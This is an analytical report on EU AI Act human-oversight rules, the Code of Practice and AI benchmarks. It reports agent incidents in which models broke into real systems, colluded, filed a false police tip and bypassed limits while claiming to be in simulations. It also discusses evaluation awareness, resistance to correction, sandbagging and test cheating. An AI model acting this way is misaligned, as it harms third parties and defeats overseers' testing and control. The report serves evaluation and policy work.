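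The forced-error mode is also optional. AESIA lists it as a measure against automation bias, but says in its detailed description that the system "may include" it. The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can help a provider or deployer demonstrate compliance, including descriptions of the governance model, the system's level of autonomy and the mechanism for interrupting it. Only one concerns forced errors, a manual describing the function. None records how the overseers performed, so a company could produce all 32 without showing that anyone had caught an error.

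AESIA does ask for records that would make such an assessment possible. The system should log both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. In the benefits example, the log would contain 61 overrides. The office could recheck those cases, along with a random sample of the approved ones, to estimate how many errors its overseer catches and misses. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies review how effective their oversight has been. They consider this the most demanding of their oversight measures, and it would be demanding here too, because the office would have to find 8 missed errors among 939 approved decisions.

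AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. This avoids the harm that can occur when the system acts first and a person checks later. But if the employer doesn't provide enough staff, an official could have only eight hours to review 1,000 files, and would formally validate every decision without time to check each one properly.

### Testing in the draft European standard

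The guide refers to prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard that then covered human oversight. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the draft as a source of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance. That month, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, listed the planned content on oversight, including links to risk management, technical measures, measures for deployers, special rules for biometric identification and information for the instructions for use, such as the skills overseers need. The list did not include a test of whether oversight works.

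The current draft, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on testing for automation bias. In the contents list from DIN, it follows a clause on awareness of the bias, so the drafters evidently treat awareness and testing as separate tasks. The heading doesn't show whether the test is compulsory, whether it requires real overseers, or what result would count as a failure. The clause probably doesn't contain a detailed protocol, because it shares one page with the awareness clause and the start of the next topic.

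Even a compulsory test for automation bias would measure only part of effective oversight. The official who has 30 seconds to do two minutes' work may miss most of the system's errors even without trusting it. Other clauses in the draft cover overload and the periodic review of who is assigned to oversee the system. The draft also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event. These would need different tests, because an overseer who waits for alerts can't catch an error that doesn't trigger one.

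VDE points out that the AI Act already requires providers to include an assessment of their human oversight measures in their technical documentation. Either a checklist or an experiment with 50 benefits officials and 92 planted errors might satisfy that wording. Unless the final standard specifies which is necessary, providers will have good reason to choose the checklist.

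## Predictability and consistent behaviour

An overseer who knows where a system tends to go wrong can check those cases first. If the errors could be anywhere, the overseer has to check everything, and a system that acts faster than people can read may then be impossible to oversee. Both the AI Act and the Code of Practice address predictability, but neither sets a required level.

### Consistency in Article 15 and the Code

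Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Like the duty of human oversight, this duty applies to standalone systems from December 2027. It requires consistency only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A benefits system that keeps deciding 98% of applications correctly is consistent in its accuracy, even if it has also started sending applicants emails that nobody requested.

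The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks to help measure accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Article 14, on human oversight, contains no such requirement. The Commission could still encourage oversight benchmarks, because recital 74, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, refers to benchmarks for AI systems in general.

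Benchmark designers have to interpret the law before they can measure even robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the Act's legal terms and tries to connect those terms to concepts used in machine-learning research.

The Code of Practice lists "lack of performance reliability" among the propensities that can be a source of systemic risk, but gives no further detail, measure or threshold. The Code does not include it among the eight sources it names for loss of control, although that risk's definition includes the word "reliably". The Code is more specific about testing. Its glossary, on the Future of Life Institute's site, suggests running evaluations several times under different conditions, for example with different prompts.

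### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two benefits systems each get 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. System A makes all its errors on the 20 self-employed applicants, while system B's errors follow no pattern that anyone can find. Both are 98% accurate, but an official could correct all of system A's errors by checking 20 files, and would have to check all 1,000 to do the same for system B.

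System A is not necessarily better. If nobody notices the pattern, every self-employed applicant gets a wrong decision, which may well be discrimination. An office can benefit from the consistency of System A's errors only after someone has broken the average down by type of applicant.

An average can also hide a change over time. The benefits system may run on another company's language model and may become less accurate when that company releases a new version. If the share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 3%, ten more people a day get a wrong decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 95% confidence level, the provider would need to check about 3,800 decisions from each version. A test of 200 cases after each update would usually miss the rise.

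### IFEval++ and reworded instructions

A person who gives an order in slightly different words expects the same result. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this by extending IFEval, the benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. For each prompt they added nine variants, using a language model to write them:

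- Three rephrase the prompt and leave the requirement alone.
- Three add a further instruction that is compatible with the original one, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original instruction.
- Three change a detail, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words", or set a different task with the same kind of requirement.

The resulting benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups of ten prompts. Its measure, reliable@k, gives a group credit only if the model passes all k prompts in it:

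reliable@k = 1 if passed₁ + passed₂ + … + passedₖ = k, and 0 otherwise

Each "passed" is 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the average over all groups. With k = 1, only the original prompt counts, so the score is ordinary accuracy. An older measure, pass^k, runs the same prompt k times, so it detects randomness in the model's answers. Dong and colleagues mostly had each model choose its most probable next word every time, which removes most of that randomness and leaves the effect of the wording.

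GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten prompts in only 78.4% of groups. This relative fall of 18.3% was the smallest among the 46 models. The largest was 61.8%, for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model.

Part of this fall comes from requiring a model to pass ten tests in a row. The last column of the table gives the score each model would get if it passed each variant at the same rate as the originals and its failures were independent.

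| Model | Accuracy on IFEval | reliable@10 on IFEval++ | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

All five models did better than they would have if their failures were independent, so their failures cluster in particular requests. An operator may be able to learn which requests cause trouble. But a single successful test still isn't trustworthy. GPT-5 passed about 519 original prompts, and for about 95 of those it failed at least one of the nine variants.

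Higher accuracy also does not always mean that a model is more reliable. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++. Another open model had higher accuracy, 87.6%, but scored only 57.1% on reliable@10.

One bad prompt can fail a whole group, so errors in the benchmark matter more than usual. If 1% of the variants were impossible to satisfy or scored wrongly, about 9% of groups would contain at least one such variant, enough to explain half of GPT-5's fall. The true share is probably much lower, since the automatic checker caught 99.9% of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. The rephrasings are a cleaner test because they keep the requirement exactly the same. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of groups, so wording alone accounts for a loss of five or six percentage points.

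Small changes to a number in an instruction can also affect whether a model follows it. In a pilot with Qwen3 8B, changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts it had passed, which users would be unlikely to expect or test for.

An operator could tolerate some unreliability if a model's confidence ratings showed in advance which instructions it was likely to miss. Dong and colleagues prompted two small models to rate their confidence before answering and compared the ratings with the results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the ratings scored 0.55 and 0.52. A simple statistical model trained on the models' internal activations scored about 0.76 for both, which is still too low for an operator to rely on when deciding which instructions need a human check.

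The most effective remedy was to generate several answers and use a program to select one that met the constraint. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3 4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model. This works for word counts because software can check them before anyone sees the answer, but it doesn't work for actions that take effect on the first attempt.

IFEval++ has most of IFEval's limits and covers models that are now old. Its method is more useful than its scores. A tester could write ten versions of a stop order, such as "stop issuing refunds", "hold all refunds for now" and "no more refunds until I say so", and count a system as reliable only if it stops for all ten.

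### How rare a failure a test can rule out

If a future model passes all 541 original prompts, the same calculation as for the 300 runs without an unrequested shutdown gives its highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)⁵⁴¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.55%

At that rate, the model would fail about 5,500 times in a million uses. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer whenever there are no failures.

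| Independent trials, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 541 | 0.55% | 5,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in the 541 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.55% to about 0.88%. Either figure may be acceptable for missed word limits, but the provider of an agent that moves money or switches power lines would probably want to rule out failure rates too low for a benchmark of a few hundred prompts to detect.

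The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, repeating that prompt 541 times provides no more evidence than running it once. Running all ten versions of each prompt gives 5,410 responses, but ten versions of one request are likely to succeed or fail together, so the responses are equivalent to somewhere between 541 and 5,410 independent trials.

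It also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and running more of the same trials doesn't make that more likely. Three million English writing tasks without a failure would reveal very little about how often an agent misuses a password it finds on a server.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. Tests that run one agent at a time, such as IFEval, MASK and ShutdownMod, can't show what hundreds of agents will do together. OpenAI later committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according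 to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company found cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic had identified four incidents, which involved seven test runs and four models. In every run, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

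In its assessment, Anthropic blames the incidents on two tendencies. Its earlier tests had found milder forms of both, which it described in the system cards it publishes with its models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that let it continue. For example, in a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical but then found reasons to do it. The other is recklessness, in which a model persists with a task even when this could cause harm.

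Anthropic has added its first test using a cybersecurity exercise that gives mixed signals about whether it is real and has no permitted solution. It is also adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents, and it expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

An overall score can hide a problem, as happened before the release of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it because the small difference in test results did not outweigh the staff's clear preference,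 and now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

The incidents were very rare in the runs Anthropic examined. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six of the seven incident runs, or about one in 23,500 transcripts. A random sample of 541 transcripts would have contained none of the six about 98% of the time. The incidents were also clustered, since four of the runs came from the same exercise and involved attacks on the same target.

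Under other conditions, such behaviour was common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This rate doesn't count quite the same thing as the rate of one in 23,500, which comes from 141,000 transcripts that also cover other models and exercises. Still, nobody could have predicted a rate of one in five from the lower figure. An operator needs the rate for conditions like its own, because an average over everything a developer has tested can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

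The behaviour also occurred outside attacks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, some on US government agency websites. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data without the required token or payment, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

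Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Before releasing the model, Anthropic had tested its safety as an agent, its alignment and its tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (*Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*). These tests seem relevant to a false police report, but they cover only the tasks testers choose, while a model with internet access can come across any form on any website. Anthropic has since restricted some internet access during testing.

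### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes test results less trustworthy because the model may behave differently in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real jobs but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will then measure a rate of 0.1%, and running more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

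Counting how often a model mentions a test, as xAI did for Grok 4.20, gives only a lower limit on how often it suspects one. Anthropic also studied its incidents experimentally. Researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in a run's record and edited the evidence it saw to test whether its actions changed.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet. Clearer evidence that the systems were real led it to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the run without the earlier context. The model could apparently interpret the evidence, but its interpretation was biased while it had a task to finish. Its internal activations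 gave weak evidence that it was less sure than it claimed.

Mythos 5 behaved badly while wrongly claiming that it was in a test. The more common worry is that models behave well because they think they are being tested. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this mistake, since many training environments are simulations and a model could learn to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain. Making tests harder to recognise is not enough to fix the problem, because the model also has to behave acceptably when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a test or simulation.

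The other models in the incidents behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually carried on with the attack. The original run alone would therefore have been misleading about how the model tends to behave.

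Anthropic then built simulated tests based on the incidents. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a cybersecurity exercise, tried to leave its test environment during ordinary technical work, or attacked a simulated Hugging Face.

| Model | Cybersecurity exercise | Leaving the test environment | Simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% | 59% | 0% |
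| Claude Opus 5 | About 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 0% | 0% |

All three tests examine whether a model goes beyond what it has permission to do, but a model's result in one is a poor guide to its results in the others. Mythos 5 had a perfect record in the Hugging Face test and the worst record in the other two. A provider that reported only the middle column for Mythos 5.1 would show a score of zero, even though the model caused serious simulated harm in nearly a third of runs elsewhere. The Hugging Face test can detect the behaviour in principle, because a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit scoring flaws carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

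It is unclear how worrying the 30% figures are. In the cybersecurity exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Simulated colleagues whose messages read like AI-written text may give the test away. If so, the model's conclusion is reasonable, and the result may not carry over to real systems. But Mythos 5 also used the excuse that it was only in a simulation when it was acting on the real internet. A test that the model correctly identifies as a test can't distinguish a reasonable conclusion from an excuse.

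The Code asks providers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers and to test it in conditions that match how they expect people to use it. Records of real use match those conditions most closely, so a provider can compare the behaviour they show with the model's test results and treat a large difference as a sign that the tests are misleading. Developers can also stop some behaviour they failed to predict. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Both approaches depend on seeing what a model is doing, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

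## Which control risks public benchmarks cover, and where scores reduce legal duties

Comparing a model's test results with its behaviour in real use helps only with risks that somebody has tested. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) counted how many questions in well-known benchmarks relate to each source of risk in the EU's Code of Practice. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Other work has since cited this finding as a fact about public benchmarks in general, which is more than the study can support.

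### The Bench-2-CoP count

Prandi and colleagues reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. They chose five of those and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, makes up 59% of them, and BBQ, a test of social bias, makes up another 30%. The other four test common sense, difficult reasoning and the tendency to repeat popular misconceptions.

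Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. The list of labels had 13 capabilities and nine propensities, while the final Code has 14 and ten. Experts classified 597 of the questions by hand to check the labels. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the relevant questions concerned each category, then averaged the shares across the six benchmarks. Hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact, averaged 61.6%, and lack of reliability averaged 31.2%. The shares for all categories total more than 100% because one question can have several labels. Most of the roughly 105,000 questions labeled hallucination test for it only incidentally, because about 89,000 come from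 MMLU, where a wrong answer to any factual question counted as a hallucination.

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so Prandi and colleagues made their own assignment. For loss of control, they found 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total:

| Source of risk | Questions |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Pursuing its own goals or seeking power | 15 |
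| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The 0.4% figure overstates how well the benchmarks cover control risks, because most of the 813 questions on misalignment come from MMLU and test knowledge of ethical theories. A model that can define utilitarianism won't necessarily do what its operator intends. Without those 813 questions, only 31 remain, about one in 6,300.

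### What the zero describes

All six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, with no running agent to stop and no monitor to evade. Choosing them made a count of zero for evading oversight almost certain. The researchers left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, although OpenAI and Anthropic both reported scores on it. They also included no instruction-following benchmark.

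Other groups had already published tests for all three missing capabilities. METR's RE-Bench (2024) compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) breaks self-replication into steps, such as obtaining computing power. In SHADE-Arena (2025), agents try to complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety tests exist and that companies commission confidential ones. Their study gives good support for a narrower conclusion, that the benchmarks developers most often reported in public gave almost no evidence about loss of control. This is useful to a regulator who receives mostly MMLU scores. But they also write that "we lack any standardized method" to detect when capabilities related to loss of control emerge, which doesn't follow from a study of six benchmarks. Caban goes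 further and says the finding of zero coverage holds across "the entire public benchmark corpus".

If the 597 questions used to check Gemini's labels against human labels included none about evading oversight, the kappa can't show whether Gemini would have recognised one. But Gemini probably didn't miss many, given what the six benchmarks contain.

### Tests of agents since 2025

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), a later audit, covers the kind of test that Bench-2-CoP left out. It examined 102 multi-step agent evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. In 87 of them, testers recorded whether the agent acted outside its permitted scope or broke the task's specification, so there is no longer a general shortage of tests for overstepping. But only 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 recorded both overstepping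 and safe stopping.

Recording both matters because an agent that can't finish its task has to do something else. ImpossibleBench, one of the benchmarks in the audit, gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Allowing GPT-5 to flag a task for a human cut its cheating rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%. But the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so we can't tell from its score how much of the fall came from agents stopping.

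Bouke models an agent's work as a series of attempts. On each one, the agent has some chance of escaping its permitted scope (e), completing the task (s) or stopping safely (g), and otherwise it tries again. If these chances stay constant and add up to h, the probability that it escapes within K attempts is

(e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of finishing the job on each attempt, and never stops voluntarily. It will escape in 9% of jobs if it is limited to ten attempts, but in 43% if the limit is 100. If it also has an 8% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, its chance of escaping within 100 attempts falls from 43% to 10%. A score from a benchmark with a ten-attempt limit could therefore greatly understate the escape risk of an agent that can make many more attempts. The chances may also change as the agent nears its limit, and 90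 of the evaluations don't state whether the agent knows what its limit is.

An escape needs an agent that tries and an environment that lets it succeed. In one evaluation, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. A benchmark that counted only successes would report 12%, although the agent tried in 92% of runs. The test environment's barriers account for much of the difference, and a customer's system may have weaker ones. Only 11 of the 102 evaluations score blocked attempts separately.

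A model can also try to stop and be unable to. In a January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a configuration error prevented the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would conclude that the model had failed to stop.

The audit's counts are approximate, since one person did the main extraction and read only 67 of the 102 evaluations in full. Bouke counted a distinction, such as that between blocked and successful attempts, as absent if a paper did not mention it.

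There is now also a public score with "loss of control" as a heading. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four main risks and tested 18 models. Their Systemic Risk Index uses answers to reworded versions of the items and to versions set in a realistic job, with background documents and a conversation history. It excludes answers to the original items, which models may have seen in training.

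The index offers an average score and a worst-case score, which takes a model's lowest result on each item. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both average 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36. Taking the lowest of several results will lower almost any model's score, even if its lapses are random. Still, an operator who can't choose how users word their requests probably learns more from the worst-case score.

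Users can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 overall if capability has no weight, about 57 if it has half the weight, and 40 if it has all the weight. In that last case, two equally capable models get the same result even if they behave very differently.

The index fills only part of the gap. AI judges graded about 12,000 responses, but only 550 concerned loss of control, and human raters checked five of those. The tested models answer in text, so the tests don't require anyone to stop or retrain a model. Emmerson and colleagues state that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, but this may be hard to convey. In their survey, 20 of 21 people said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

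### How COMPL-AI treats human oversight

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) designed a set of benchmarks around the AI Act. They translated the Act's requirements into technical ones, matched these to existing benchmarks where they could, and tested 12 language models. They warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software.

The framework follows six ethical principles in the Act, but Guldimann and colleagues include no benchmark for the first, human agency and oversight. They argue that this principle concerns society and whole systems, so it "does not impose any technical requirements on the base models". They are right that testing a model alone can't establish that oversight is effective, since that also depends on staffing. But the model's behavior affects oversight too. For example, a model might ignore a verified order to stop, and ShutdownMod has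 since shown that testers can measure this.

COMPL-AI does address one part of Article 14, under transparency. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, and COMPL-AI approaches this by testing whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An official with a well-calibrated system could check the least certain decisions first, though the calibration would need testing on benefit decisions rather than the trivia questions COMPL-AI uses.

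Guldimann and colleagues also identify "corrigibility" as a requirement but don't test it, because it has no clear technical definition or benchmark and, they explain, depends heavily on parts of the system outside the model. They derive it from Article 7, which deals with changes to the Act's list of high-risk uses. One factor in those changes is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. For example, a city can reverse a wrongly refused benefit regardless of the model's properties. AI safety researchers usually use corrigibility to mean that a model doesn't resist people who try to correct it or shut it down, so a future benchmark for one meaning would not cover the other.

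The software has changed since 2024, but as of March 2026, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* still listed human oversight as a principle with no benchmarks under it. Support for the Code of Practice was still planned. IFBench was under capabilities and MASK under "societal alignment", which is sensible because it doesn't present either benchmark as evidence of oversight. However, a provider could run every test, see no bad result for oversight and mistake the missing result for a pass.

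### What the Code requires of evaluations

The Code sets a much higher standard for evidence than a public leaderboard does. Under its Appendix 3, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the evaluations in a full risk assessment must meet three scientific conditions:

- Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. The Code suggests using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data.
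- External validity means that the results hold outside the test setting. A provider can support this by documenting how that setting differs from real use.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

IFBench does well on reproducibility because its code and prompts are public, but its internal validity suffers if developers train models on similar constraints.

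Providers must also use strong elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. They may need to give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training, and must at least match what relevant attackers could achieve. Running a benchmark once with default settings will rarely meet this requirement.

Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also test it, unless the provider has searched properly and found none or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The provider's report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see more than the score. Lighter tests during development don't have to follow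 Appendix 3.

These rules cover propensities as well as capabilities, but the Code gives capabilities priority when a provider decides how much risk is acceptable. For loss of control, the provider must define risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. A limit on lying, such as xAI's, could therefore supplement a capability tier but not replace it.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

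A full assessment takes weeks, and repeating it for a smaller or slightly modified version of a model might reveal little. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore lets a provider compare a new model, risk by risk, with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that the provider reported to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

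The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The provider doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to occur.
- On relevant "light-weight benchmarks" of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, the new model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
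- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased.

The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, so it can't choose a small, noisy benchmark and treat every difference as chance.

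If a model qualifies for loss of control, the provider does not have to arrange outside evaluations of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to study it afterwards. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. Under the Code, providers also do not have to publish a summary of the report for similarly safe or safer models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code's limits on publication because they reduce public scrutiny of how companies manage risk.

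The provider must still run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and justify to the AI Office why the model qualifies. The route reduces only a signatory's commitments under the Code. The AI Act's duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks still apply.

### A model with equal scores that resists correction

Suppose a company has released a coding model that passed a full assessment, then trains a new version with more practice on long jobs. Both versions score 71% on a benchmark of general ability, and when told to disable a monitor in tests, both succeed 40% of the time. But when a user changes the goal halfway through an ordinary job, the old version resists and keeps pursuing the original goal 1% of the time, and the new version 5%. Over 100,000 such changes, the new version would fail 5,000 times, compared with 1,000 for the old one.

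The benchmark comparison would not detect this, because it covers only capabilities and the scores are equal. The condition about how the risk could occur might not detect it either. The company's earlier assessment probably already included a scenario in which the model resists correction, and the new version makes that scenario more likely without changing its steps. The AI Office could argue that a fivefold increase is a material difference, but the text is open to other readings.

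The condition about known differences should cover this case if the company has measured the 5%. The condition explicitly mentions propensities, and the Code lists harmful resistance to goal modification as one of them. If the company had both figures, it could hardly claim to know of no relevant difference.

The outcome is less certain if the company never tested how the two versions respond to correction. The Code requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the company might argue that "and/or" allowed it to test capabilities alone. The Code weakens that argument by also requiring the report to the AI Office to describe the model's propensities and how they differ from those of the company's other models. Even without a formal test, complaints from staff who had trouble redirecting the new version could also count as reasonable grounds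 to believe the risk had increased.

In 50 runs of each version, the company would typically see two or three cases of resistance from the new version and one or none from the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need about 280 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Under the safety-margin rule, the company shouldn't treat an inconclusive small test as evidence that the two versions are the same.

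The conditions would therefore catch a known increase in resistance but could miss one that nobody had looked for. This matters because a model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators, who might have looked for it. A model that resists correction might also deliberately underperform on the capability benchmarks, which would help it qualify. The Code's elicitation rules are meant to prevent this, but they are hard to satisfy with lightweight tests.

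Some protection remains after release. The company may have to update its report after a serious incident or near miss involving the new version or a similar model. If the old version loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and the new version could stay on the market during that time.

The simplest remedy would be to add to the benchmark condition a comparison of how often each version tries to resist correction. A company can already do this voluntarily by giving both versions the same few hundred jobs and correcting them halfway through each one. It should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because equal numbers of successful attempts might show only that the same barriers stopped both versions.

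The Code has another exemption that depends on capability alone. A provider doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download something better. But the commitment also includes sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. An exempt model could be more likely than the open one to attempt this, yet its provider would need a sandbox only if the provider's own risk assessment called for one.
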